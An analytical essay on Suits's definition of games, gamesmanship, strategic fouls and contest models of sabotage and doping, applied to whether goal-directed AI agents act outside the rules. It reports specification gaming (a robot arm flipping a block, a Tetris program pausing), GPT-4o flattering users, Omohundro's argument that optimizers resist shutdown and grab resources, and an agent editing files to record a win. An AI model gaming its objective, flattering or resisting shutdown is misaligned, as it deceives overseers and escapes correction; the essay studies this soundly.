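# Human gamesmanship as evidence about when goal-directed agents act outside the game

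## What it means to act outside the game

People who compete for a prize can try to play better, or they can act on something other than the play, such as the conditions, the opponent's nerves, the officials, or their own blood through doping. Suppose a chess player is behind with three games left in a match that has a large cash prize for the winner. The player can spend the evening studying the opponent's openings. The player can also complain to the arbiter (the referee in chess) that the lights over the board are too bright, or try to unsettle the opponent by offering a draw every few moves. Or the player can use a phone in the washroom to consult an engine, a chess program that finds far better moves than any human can.

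Any of the four might lead to the cheque, but only studying is clearly part of playing chess. Explaining why requires a definition of a game.

### Suits's account of a game

Most philosophers of sport start from the definition of game-playing that Bernard Suits developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) identified four elements. The first is the pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game), which can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball lying in a hole or a runner being first across a line. The second is the means that the game permits for reaching that goal. The third is the constitutive rules, which define the game by forbidding more efficient means. For example, shooting a boxer would keep him down for a count of ten, but the rules of boxing forbid it. The fourth is the lusory attitude, the player's acceptance of those rules because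 they make the game possible. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The lusory attitude is the odd part of Suits's definition of a game. Runners stay off the infield solely because a rule forbids crossing it, even though crossing would be safe. Suits thought that, outside games, this was about the worst reason anyone could give for avoiding a course of action.

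*What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) describes the goal of chess, in a restricted sense, as having one's pieces positioned so that the opponent's king cannot move. A player could reach such a position by sliding a knight along a diagonal, which the rules forbid, but nobody would have won. The international chess federation's rule book likewise makes checkmate the objective but counts it as a win only if the move that produced it was legal (FIDE, 2022).

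Hickson (2022), in *Illusory checkmates*, objects that chess has no pre-lusory goal and so falls outside the definition. The objection has some merit, since Suits could describe the trapped king only "in terms of the rules of chess". But it matters little for the case of the cheque, because a cheque can be described without the rules of chess and a player can want one without caring how the pieces move.

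### Two goals that recommend the same moves

In everyday speech, "winning" covers both getting the prize and getting it by permitted means, but Suits distinguished the two. A golfer who lies about the score may go home with the trophy but has not won at golf. A poker player who decides to cheat for the pot has, on this view, changed goals from winning a game to gaining money.

The two goals can produce identical behaviour for a long time. Suits imagined a labyrinth with paper walls. One person inside just wants to get out, but would rather not damage the walls. Another wants to get out by solving the labyrinth. Both walk the same corridors and try the same turnings until a friend arrives in a helicopter and offers a lift, which only the first person accepts.

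An optimizer is any person, organisation or machine that selects actions by how well they serve a goal. Its action space is everything it could physically do, including actions it hasn't thought of or isn't permitted to take. Its considered actions are the ones in that space that it weighs when it chooses. C is the set of the chess player's considered actions, P is the set of actions the rules permit, and p(a) is the chance that action a brings the cheque. A player who wants the cheque takes the action in C with the highest p(a), while a player who wants to win at chess takes the one with the highest p(a) among those that are also in P.

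Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evening's study gives a 30% chance of winning the cheque and using the hidden engine gives an 80% chance, after allowing for the risk of getting caught. If neither player has thought of the engine, both study. Once the engine is in C, one player uses it and the other still studies. In general, the two goals lead to the same action whenever the best action in C is also in P.

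The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) infers from Suits's account that a person who has resolved to break the rules whenever nobody would notice is not really playing, even if no such chance ever comes. An observer could not tell this person from a real player, so a clean record is weak evidence about what someone is after.

Why a competitor doesn't act outside the game also matters, because different restraints fail under different conditions. Someone who has never thought of using a chess engine may think of it after reading about a scandal. Someone who fears the arbiter's search may start using one when the searches stop. Moral objection is another restraint, which Suits contrasted with the lusory attitude. In his example, a bystander could save a life only by killing the attacker, but refuses because killing is wrong. The bystander's reason comes from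 outside any game. A person who wants a game of chess needs no such reason to leave the phone switched off, since an engine's moves would not give them what they want.

### Sorting the conduct

Most of the conduct at issue can be sorted by whether the rules forbid it and whether it raises the competitor's own performance or lowers a rival's.

| Conduct | Do the rules forbid it? | Whose performance changes? | Example |
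|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | No | One's own rises | Studying openings overnight |
| Gamesmanship | No | Usually the rival's falls | Coughing as a golfer is about to putt |
| Strategic foul | Yes, and the player expects the penalty | Usually the rival's falls | Pulling back an attacker to stop a break |
| Cheating | Yes, and the player hopes to escape notice | Either | Consulting a hidden engine |
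| Doping | Yes | One's own rises | Taking a banned drug |
| Sabotage | Often | The rival's falls, at some cost to the saboteur | Damaging a rival's equipment |

The rows overlap. Doping, the use of banned performance-enhancing drugs or methods, is usually cheating. Sabotage can also be cheating, or it can stay within the letter of the rules and count as gamesmanship.

Gamesmanship means seeking an advantage by dubious means that the rules do not forbid. The humorist Stephen Potter popularized the word in his 1947 book *The Theory and Practice of Gamesmanship*, subtitled the art of winning games without actually cheating. Potter traced the idea to a tennis match in which he and the philosopher C. E. M. Joad were losing to two younger, fitter students. Joad hit a return into the back netting, about twelve feet beyond the line, and asked the students to say clearly whether the ball was in or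 out. The hint that they had been rude put the polite students off for the rest of the match, which Potter and Joad won. Joad's request broke no rule of tennis, so it is compatible with Suits's definition, which considers only whether the means are permitted.

Other philosophers, known as conventionalists, hold that a sport consists of unwritten norms as well as written rules. In football, for example, players customarily put the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention. On this view, a player can act against the game without breaking a written rule.

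The line between permitted and forbidden play also moves, sometimes during a match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn, played when the rules barred base runners from interfering with fielders. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate, so he was no longer a runner, and he obstructed the Brooklyn catcher while a teammate ran home. The run should have stood by the letter of the rules, but the umpire called the teammate out, and the rule-makers later closed the loophole.

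The written rules of chess leave very little room for gamesmanship. FIDE's *Article 11* forbids distracting or annoying the opponent "in any manner whatsoever", including by making unreasonable claims or draw offers, so a player who keeps offering draws is breaking a rule. A complaint about the lights is harder to classify, because the arbiter has to judge whether it is reasonable. If there is real glare, the complaint is fair and may help both players. If the player can see perfectly well, it is an unreasonable claim. The rule on phones is clearer, since a player found with an unapproved device loses the game unless the event has set a milder penalty. Players may study their notes all night before a game but may not read them once play starts.

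Cheating and strategic fouls both break a rule for advantage, so the two tests do not separate them, but concealment does. Black (2026), in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, discusses Luis Suárez's handball in the 2010 World Cup quarter-final between Uruguay and Ghana. Extra time was nearly over and a Ghanaian shot was going in when Suárez stopped it on the goal line with his hands. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick. Ghana missed it, and Uruguay won the shootout. A cheat's plan depends on going unnoticed, whereas Suárez's plan took the punishment into account and did not need the referee to miss the handball, although that would have helped.

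Cheating can usually be defined as breaking the rules to gain an advantage while hoping not to be caught, but philosophers still disagree about difficult cases, such as deliberately breaking a rule to cancel out a referee's earlier mistake.

### Do strategic fouls belong to the game?

Suits saw that rules with a fixed penalty fit his scheme badly. In hockey, it is sometimes good tactics to break such a rule and accept the punishment. He did not think a player who does this has stopped playing or is necessarily playing badly. His view leaves open whether the foul is a legitimate move or a wrong that the sport punishes lightly.

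The philosopher Robert Simon defended some of these fouls by treating the penalty as a price. His favourite example is the last minutes of a close basketball game, when the trailing team fouls on purpose to stop the clock. The opponents get two free throws, worth a point each, and the fouling team then has the ball and a chance at a three-point shot. Simon argued that if the free throws compensate the opponents fairly, the foul is a strategic option that the team pays for, much as a driver pays for a licence. He added that the teams should be about equal in skill, the fouling side should have no reasonable chance of winning by ordinary play, and the foul must not take away a major advantage that the opponents earned by skill. Suárez's handball seems to fail the last condition.

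Imbrišević (2020), in *Paying to Break the Rules*, replies that only the rule-breaker sees the penalty as a price. Some drivers treat the fine for parking in a disabled space as a fee because they can afford it. They would stop if the sentence were twenty years of hard labour, and the law never offered them the space for sale. Similarly, he argues, no rule book or governing body offers fouling as an option. He adds that game designers set most penalties with clumsy or hot-headed fouls in mind, so the penalties often don't restore the victim of a calculated foul to its earlier position.

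Recent evidence from basketball counts against the first half of that reply. The NFHS (2026), which writes rules for American high-school sport, describes fouling to stop the clock as "an accepted coaching and playing strategy". Officials still penalise the contact, but the NFHS comes very close to listing the foul among the options. The second half of the reply holds up better. Ghana had a near-certain goal and received a kick that it could miss. Chess restores the opponent's position fully. After an illegal move, FIDE has the arbiter put the position back and give the opponent two extra minutes, and a second illegal move normally loses the game, so a player gains nothing by making one on purpose.

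In *Strategic Fouls* (2017), Erin Flynn takes a position between the two, arguing that many such fouls deserve to be excused even if nothing justifies them, because playing to win cannot rank below playing skilfully. An optimizer that pursues only the prize can weigh a breach with a known penalty like any other move, whether or not the breach is justified or excusable.

### Specification gaming

Designers of AI systems face a related problem when they specify a goal for a machine. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its human example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks.

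One of their machine examples comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outputs that score well. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's underside. Stacking the blocks is fairly hard, and the arm instead turned the red block upside down, which raised its underside and earned the reward.

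In Suits's terms, the researchers had supplied a pre-lusory goal and no constitutive rule against flipping. The arm broke no rule, so it did not cheat in the way a player with a hidden phone does. It could also have done this without any notion of what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker algorithm might never have found such a solution, while a very good one can exploit even a slight error in the goal. A better search reaches actions that the designer did not think to prohibit.

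A surprising solution does not by itself indicate a problem. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The rules of Go at least determine which moves are legal, whereas a robot arm has no such rules unless someone writes them.

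The questions are when goal-directed agents start to consider actions outside the game, what has held them back, and how much of the human record applies to capable AI agents. Several kinds of evidence can help answer them. Philosophical argument can establish what follows from having a goal, and formal models can show when sabotage or doping would benefit a competitor. Case histories document what particular competitors did, but not how common it was. In natural experiments, a league or government changes the incentives for its own reasons, and researchers can compare conduct before and after. Laboratory contests let researchers watch sabotage directly, though for small stakes. Surveys and drug-test records provide estimates of how many athletes dope, and enforcement records show whom officials caught and how. Tests of AI systems let researchers observe the agents themselves, but in settings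 the testers chose.

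## The argument: does trying to win imply reaching beyond the board?

Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot built to win at chess will, unless its designers are very careful, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because more resources help with almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), also by Omohundro, makes the argument from a single premise, that a robot plays no chess while it is off.

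The argument depends on Omohundro's idea of an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish its goal. Omohundro also assumes that the system can model the future effects of its actions to some extent. Such a system would reach beyond the board whenever doing so helped. Whether any chess program is such a system is a separate question.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues that trying to win does not imply reaching beyond the board. Programmers define a search space, the positions and moves that the program examines, and on this view the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power only lets the program search the same space more thoroughly. The post concedes that a wider space would be dangerous. Someone who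 teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants should not be surprised if it kills its opponent.

### Why AlphaGo makes no threats

David Spies asked why the Go program AlphaGo never arranges its stones to spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. This case is harder because AlphaGo could do it with legal moves alone, so the strategy lies inside its search space. Spies thought AlphaGo wouldn't start doing this even with unlimited computing power or a larger board, on which letters would be easier to form.

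His answer is that AlphaGo's model of the game contains no human psychology. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, illustrates this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the program's inputs and outputs. For Go, the input is the position of both players' stones over the last eight time steps, plus whose turn it is. The output is a probability for each of 362 moves (19 × 19 points and a pass) and a number v, which estimates the final result. Chess has 4,672 possible moves in this scheme, and the program sets the probability of any illegal one to zero. To choose a move, AlphaZero uses the rules to simulate many continuations and favours those with a high v. The simulations don't include a player who reads the board or feels afraid.

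Training uses the same few quantities. The program plays both sides of a game, and the final position gives a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. An update then reduces the squared error (z − v)² and moves the program's probabilities towards the moves its search favoured. The designers add random noise so that the program tries unusual moves. If the noise happened to produce stones in the shape of a word, the opponent, which is the same program, would respond to them as stones, and they would affect z only through their merit as Go moves. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, and none could have rewarded it for spelling out a threat.

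People who replied to Spies emphasised training too. One pointed out that AlphaGo learned from self-play or from imitating top players, which gave it very little data to model a person. They expected a version trained against very accurate simulations of humans to learn intimidation reasonably well, particularly if the simulated humans never learned to ignore it. Another compared AlphaGo to someone trying to threaten aliens without a shared language, and suggested an experiment in which spelling "I WIN" on the board wins the game. Researchers could then see which training methods lead a system to discover the trick, though they would have to start with something shorter because random play would almost never complete the phrase.

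Spies generalized from the case by imagining a stock-picking system that can send requests to Wikipedia. The website may have a security flaw that the system is physically able to exploit, but the system will not look for one if its model of web requests contains no such flaws. This argument is less reassuring for a system whose training text describes security flaws at length.

### Many goals fit the same legal moves

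The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses the chess engine Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, and when the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another.

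*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this describes the engine only when it is choosing among valid chess moves. A chess bot doesn't claim a win when its opponent makes an illegal move, or reply with illegal moves of its own. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or seek out more games to win.

The post argues from utility functions, which score each outcome by how strongly an agent prefers it. One function might give a 1 to checkmate by legal moves, another to any checkmate on the board, and another to the tournament website listing the engine as the winner. An engine that can make only legal moves would play the same chess under all three. Suppose ten actions outside the rules became available, and each could rank either above or below the best legal move. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to rank them, all consistent with the games already played,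 and the agent prefers every outside action to ordinary play in only one of them. According to the post, training on chess has no mechanism for selecting functions that extend to the real world as "trying to win". A network that used neurons to represent the real world would also have fewer left for chess.

Counting the possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is, because training doesn't choose among them at random. The argument is convincing for a bot that represents only board positions, but weaker for a system that starts with a detailed picture of the world, since "whatever gets the win recorded" may be fairly simple for it to learn.

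A commenter who works at MIRI and worked on *The Problem* agreed that chess systems are safe, but for a different reason. The commenter thought these systems do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs. Someone could list every move in advance and check that none is liable to kill anybody, which would be hopeless for a properly general system. The commenter had never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimization would make a chess bot dangerous. The commenter said *The Problem* mentions Stockfish to answer people who think AI will never outdo humans at cognitive tasks or pursue a goal robustly over many steps.

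The post's author replied that the narrowness of the training matters, not the number of outputs. A language model can produce any text, but the author believed that training one to play chess would give it no desire to win, because the training would not reward such a desire.

The threat on the Go board supports the author's doubt about counting outputs. A single stone is harmless, but a threat would be a sequence of moves, and ten moves already allow more than 10²⁵ sequences, too many for anyone to inspect. A short list of outputs can also include a way around the game. A program by Tom Murphy, which played Nintendo games by pressing the controller's buttons, learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. The pause hurt nobody, so it would have passed the commenter's safety check, even though it was not good play.

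The author's claim about language models is harder to accept. A language model has learned about opponents, cheating and computers from text before its chess training begins. If that training rewards wins and lets the model do more than submit legal moves, it could also reward using this knowledge. Another commenter on the post similarly contrasted AlphaGo, which learns almost nothing about its opponent from the board, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which somehow learned to win users' approval by flattering them.

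### Testing for a goal

Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, so a chess-playing AI qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. *Chess bots do not have goals* requires that the goal also explain what the bot does in the real world. Two people using these different definitions could agree about everything a chess bot will do and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

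*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, offers a test that depends less on the choice of definition. It compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which works through the possible continuations, assumes the opponent will always reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position, and with the right table it plays identically to the first.

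If we reverse the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table keeps giving the old moves and loses to any halfway competent opponent. Assuming that the player is trying to win therefore lets us predict the minimax program's behaviour in the new game, but not the table's. Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed if people can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. This definition has to exclude contrived goals such as "follow this particular table", and Shah admits to having no theoretical way to do that.

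AlphaZero would probably fall between the two programs. Its search uses the rules directly, so it would score a reversed result correctly whenever its search reached the end of a game. But its estimates of unfinished positions come from games played under the old rules, and they would mislead it until it retrained.

However, passing Shah's test doesn't imply reaching beyond the board. The minimax program passes but would never bribe an opponent, because it searches only moves in the game. Reversing the rules shows whether a goal carries over to a new game with the same kind of moves. Bribery would require the goal to carry over to a new kind of action, and to test for that, an experimenter has to make such an action available.

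Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. "Winning by permitted means" likewise adds one condition to "winning", and Suits's example of the two people in the paper labyrinth shows that such a difference can stay hidden for a long time.

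Looking inside the system may not reveal the difference either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large AI systems because the networks were tiny by comparison, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the classifiers could be at fault. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, an approach similar to Shah's test, but acknowledge the difficulty that people may use AI agents quite differently in future.

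### Where a wider goal could come from

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020) that AlphaZero could not acquire broader goals by itself, however strong it became. They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to want the salad. AlphaZero's desire, as they describe it, is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it instead wanted to win chess matches, and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

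Their argument rests on a difference between beliefs and desires. An agent can correct its beliefs and learn new ones by observing the world. But they say new desires come only from older desires or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can lead to a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to a desire for more opponents.

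*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* counters that training is itself a source of desires. An AI that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires, and training gives it a desire to win by changing its parameters. If desires could come only from older desires, no agent could acquire its first. Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, so this objection is weaker than it looks. They and the reply still disagree about whether the training process counts as part of the agent, which the reply argues is an arbitrary choice. A commenter on the reply added that the paper ignores systems that learn by imitation, such as OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, which might pick up agency from text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals.

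Jebari and Lundborg seem right about AlphaZero, but they accept that people could build a machine with a productive desire. They describe an AI with the goal of making iron that becomes more intelligent and starts planning to remove the human settlements above the ore. They think only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to create such a machine. That is little comfort if, as MIRI maintains, the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to make their models goal-oriented because such models are economically useful.

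### Four conditions for an outside action

Taken together, these exchanges suggest four conditions that have to hold before an agent deliberately acts outside the game:

1. The agent can do it.
2. The agent's model of the world includes the action and the way it would help.
3. The action serves what the agent pursues, and does so better than ordinary play.
4. No cost, rule or norm excludes it.

AlphaGo shows why the model has to include how the action would help. AlphaGo considers each of the moves that would make up a threat, but its model doesn't include an opponent who could be frightened. Trial-and-error learning complicates this condition, because a system can stumble on an outside action in training, earn a reward and repeat the action without representing why it works. The robot arm that flipped the red block may have learned to do so in this way.

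Using a hidden chess engine does not serve the goal of a player with Suits's lusory attitude (condition 3). Only fear of the arbiter rules it out for a player who wants the prize money (condition 4).

The table applies the conditions to a chess engine, a grandmaster playing for a large prize, and a language-model agent. The agent's task is to beat a chess engine, and it can run commands on the computer that stores the position.

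| Condition | Chess engine | Grandmaster | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act outside the game? | Hardly, since it only outputs moves | Yes, by talking, complaining or hiding a phone | Yes, by running commands or editing files |
| Does its model include the action and how it would help? | No, only positions, moves and results | Usually | Probably, since its training text covers files, engines and cheating |
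| Does the action serve what it pursues? | No | Yes for the cheque, no for a game of chess | Depends on its training and on how it interprets "win" |
| Does anything exclude it? | Nothing needs to | Searches, bans, reputation, conscience | Instructions, training against cheating, limited access, monitoring |

The engine's entries are not quite absolute, because an engine can do slightly more than its list of moves suggests. If it shares a computer with its opponent, it could slow the opponent down by using up memory. But AlphaZero could not plan to do this, because its inputs contain nothing about the computer.

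Grandmasters can nearly always act outside the game and generally know how it would help. When they play honestly, it is usually because of what they want or what restrains them. The human record is therefore better evidence about goals and restraints than about ability. It also provides some evidence about awareness, because a new drug or device can give competitors an option they hadn't thought of before.

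The language-model agent is much closer to the grandmaster than to the engine in ability and knowledge. Its goal is uncertain, because a request to win could mean winning by legal chess or getting the computer to record a win. Only controlled tests can show how such agents respond to that request.

### What the parties dispute

Apart from Omohundro, whose claim concerned far more powerful systems, none of these writers expects a program like AlphaZero to threaten anyone. They disagree about which condition fails. Spies grants that AlphaGo can make the threat but denies that its model includes the threat's effect. MIRI's commenter thinks a chess engine has a goal but lacks the ability to do harm in pursuit of it. *Chess bots do not have goals* denies that the engine's goal reaches past the board, as do Jebari and Lundborg. The Utrecht post says the goal could have no meaning beyond it. Shah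 offers a way to check what an agent pursues, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the check could give an objective answer.

These differences would matter if a developer gave a strong game-playing system access to a command line. If the system had been safe because its outputs were limited, this access would remove the protection. If it had been safe because its training was narrow, it should keep playing chess, at least until further training rewards it for doing something else.

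Omohundro assumes that any sufficiently powerful system will have the ability, knowledge and a suitable goal, and disputes that restraints will hold. He argues that such a system will treat any barrier to a useful action as a problem to solve. For example, if its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build another system to do the work.

That is plausible when the barrier is separate from the goal, like an arbiter's search for phones, but much less so when the rule is part of the goal, as it is for a player with the lusory attitude. Omohundro makes a related point about a chess robot that keeps an internal count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can just change the number, but that achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

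Argument alone cannot show which of these goals a particular training process will produce, since both fit the same record of honest play. It also cannot show how often an outside action would beat ordinary play, because that depends on the size of the prize, the strength of the rivals and the chance of getting caught.

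## Formal models: when sabotage and doping pay

Economists use contest theory to study how the prize, the rivals and the chance of getting caught change what a competitor does. The theory covers any situation in which people try to win a prize by spending money, time or effort they cannot get back, including promotions, elections, lawsuits and patent races as well as sport.

In the earliest models, a contestant decided only how hard to work. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), credits Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with first letting contestants harm each other as well. In *The Trouble with Tournaments*, Dye criticised paying workers by rank, partly because workers might agree to slack off together. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear found that when pay depends on how workers compare with each other, a narrow pay gap makes them less likely to undermine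 their colleagues. Many personnel managers thought fairly equal pay prevented disharmony, but Lazear doubted that it raises morale, since better workers may resent it.

### How much sabotage is worth it

Chowdhury and Gürtler write a contestant's expected payoff as

π = w₂ + p(e, s)Δw − c(e, s)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, which every contestant is guaranteed, and Δw is the prize spread, the extra amount the winner gets. Effort is e and sabotage is s. The chance of winning, p(e, s), depends on everyone's effort and sabotage, while the cost, c(e, s), depends only on the contestant's own. The cost of sabotage includes the work of doing it and hiding it, and any punishment.

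A contestant gains by adding sabotage as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. The best amount is therefore the one at which

(∂p/∂s) × Δw = ∂c/∂s

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning from a little more sabotage, multiplied by the prize spread. The right side is the cost of the extra sabotage. Suppose an hour spent spreading rumours about a colleague raises someone's chance of promotion by one percentage point. If the promotion is worth $20,000, the hour is worth $200. The same condition holds for effort, with e in place of s, so an hour of rumours and an hour of work differ only in their cost and in how much they raise the chance of promotion.

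### Three workers and one prize

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) model three workers competing for one winner's prize. Each worker's output is their own effort plus luck, minus their two rivals' sabotage. Each unit of sabotage a worker commits lowers both rivals' output by one. Luck is equally likely to be any number from −60 to 60. A worker's e units of effort cost e²/70 and s units of sabotage cost s²/20, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Sabotage costs more than the same amount of effort because a saboteur has to hide it.

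When all three workers behave alike, only luck separates them. An extra point of lead then changes the result only if the worker would otherwise have finished less than a point behind the better rival. The chance of that is 1/120, because luck ranges over 120 points. A worker can gain the point either by producing one unit more or by making both rivals produce one unit less, so effort and sabotage both raise the chance of winning by 1/120 per unit. Writing Δ for the prize spread and setting marginal gain equal to marginal cost gives:

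- Effort: Δ/120 = 2e/70, so e* = 7Δ/24
- Sabotage: Δ/120 = 2s/20, so s* = Δ/12

The asterisks mark an equilibrium, where no worker can do better by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. With a spread of 96, each worker puts in 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. Each worker's expected output is 28 − 8 − 8 = 12.

The right-hand column below covers the case where sabotage costs as much as effort, at s²/70. Harbring and Irlenbusch did not examine this case, so the column is a new calculation from their equations.

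| Per worker, with a spread of 96 | Sabotage costs s²/20 | Sabotage costs s²/70 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 28 | 28 |
| Sabotage | 8 | 28 |
| Expected output | 12 | −28 |
| Total cost to the worker | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The workers try just as hard in both cases, but when sabotage is easy they destroy more than they produce. They also gain nothing as a group, since each would still win one time in three if they all did nothing.

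At the original costs, expected output is Δ/8 per worker, so a bigger prize raises output, even though it also raises sabotage, and an employer would want one. When sabotage costs the same as effort, expected output is −7Δ/24, so a bigger prize lowers output and the employer would want a smaller one. The effect of a bigger prize reverses when sabotage costs twice as much as effort, because each unit of sabotage hurts two people.

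### Targets, numbers and prizes

The three workers are equally able. When contestants differ in ability, the theory usually predicts that the most able rival will be the main target. A contestant who expects one rival to beat all the others can't improve their own chance of winning by lowering anyone else's output. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that very able people may therefore stay out of a contest in which they expect everyone to attack them. In a contest with several rounds, a strong player may hold back early on to avoid becoming the leader.

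Players may instead attack a weak rival in an early round to knock them out, and if everyone but the last-placed contestant gets a prize, the weakest rivals become the natural targets. In contests between teams, Gürtler finds that sabotaging a team's weaker members does more damage than sabotaging its stars. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024) add, in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, that sabotage in a winner-take-all contest may level the field and make it hard for the organiser to tell who is best.

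Adding contestants weakens the motive for sabotage if each act hits only one rival, because the saboteur then shares the benefit with all the other rivals. Another new calculation illustrates this by changing the three-worker model so that each unit of sabotage hits a single rival. That unit helps only if its target turns out to be the saboteur's strongest rival, so with n contestants it raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1/120 divided by n − 1. At a spread of 96, each contestant's total sabotage is 8 with two contestants, 4 with three and 2 with five, while effort stays at 28. This effect disappears in the original model, where sabotage hits every rival at once.

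Lazear's remedy, a smaller spread, also reduces effort. Halving the spread to 48 halves sabotage from 8 to 4, but it also halves effort from 28 to 14, and expected output falls from 12 to 6. Doubling the cost of sabotage instead, to s²/10, cuts sabotage to 4 and leaves effort at 28, so expected output rises to 20. An organiser who can make sabotage costlier should therefore prefer that to reducing the spread. Chowdhury and Gürtler list several ways to do it, such as imposing heavier penalties or placing competing employees in different buildings. Another is to pass a disqualified cheat's prize to the next contestant, which gives everyone something to lose by being disqualified.

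Evidence from laboratory contests and football supports the prediction that sabotage grows with the prize spread, though the spread makes no difference under some restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

### Doping as a game between two athletes

Sabotage can vary in amount, but simple models treat doping as a yes-or-no choice. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, 2004) analyses two athletes who simultaneously decide whether to take a drug. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) restates the game with a prize a, a probability r of exposure and a cost c. The athletes are equally good, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one.

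Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure costs the athlete 200. Doping then has an expected cost of rc = 20. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A dopes | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B stays clean, A gets 80 by doping and 50 otherwise. If B dopes, A gets 30 by doping and nothing otherwise. Doping is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both dope and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by staying clean. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

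In general, both athletes dope when half the prize exceeds the expected cost of being caught (a > 2rc). With a prize of 100 and a cost of 200, officials need to catch more than 25% of dopers to stop them. Haugen warned that a weak campaign can do harm. If officials raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 20%, both athletes still dope, but each athlete's expected payoff falls from 30 to 10.

Haugen also found that legal training has the same structure as doping. If training costs C and always beats not training, two equal athletes both train whenever the value of winning, a, is greater than 2C, even though each would have the same chance of winning if neither trained. The same is true of better shoes and more expensive coaches. The rule against doping enters the model only as an expected penalty, which athletes weigh against the gain from doping without giving the rule itself any weight.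 An athlete with Suits's lusory attitude would stay clean however small the chance of exposure, but would still lose to a doped rival.

#### Unequal athletes

Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, drops the assumption that the athletes are equally good. Doping has a downside even without tests, because it may damage health, costs money and makes most people uncomfortable. The outcome depends on how this downside, as a share of the prize, compares with the improvement in an athlete's chance of winning from being the only one to dope. The underdog's improvement is at least as large as the favourite's. If the drug guarantees victory when only one athlete takes it, and the favourite normally wins 70% of the time, being the only one to dope adds 30 percentage points to the favourite's chance and 70 to the underdog's.

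Both athletes dope if the cost of doping is below 30% of the prize, and neither does if it is above 70%. In between, whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by switching, so each has to be unpredictable. This is because the underdog gains most from doping when the favourite is clean, whereas the favourite gains most when the underdog is doped and the drug would cancel the disadvantage. At a cost of 48% of the prize, Berentsen's formulas give a 55% probability that the favourite dopes and a 45% probability that the underdog does. Although the favourite is more likely to dope, it wins only about 65% of the time, less than if the drug did not exist.

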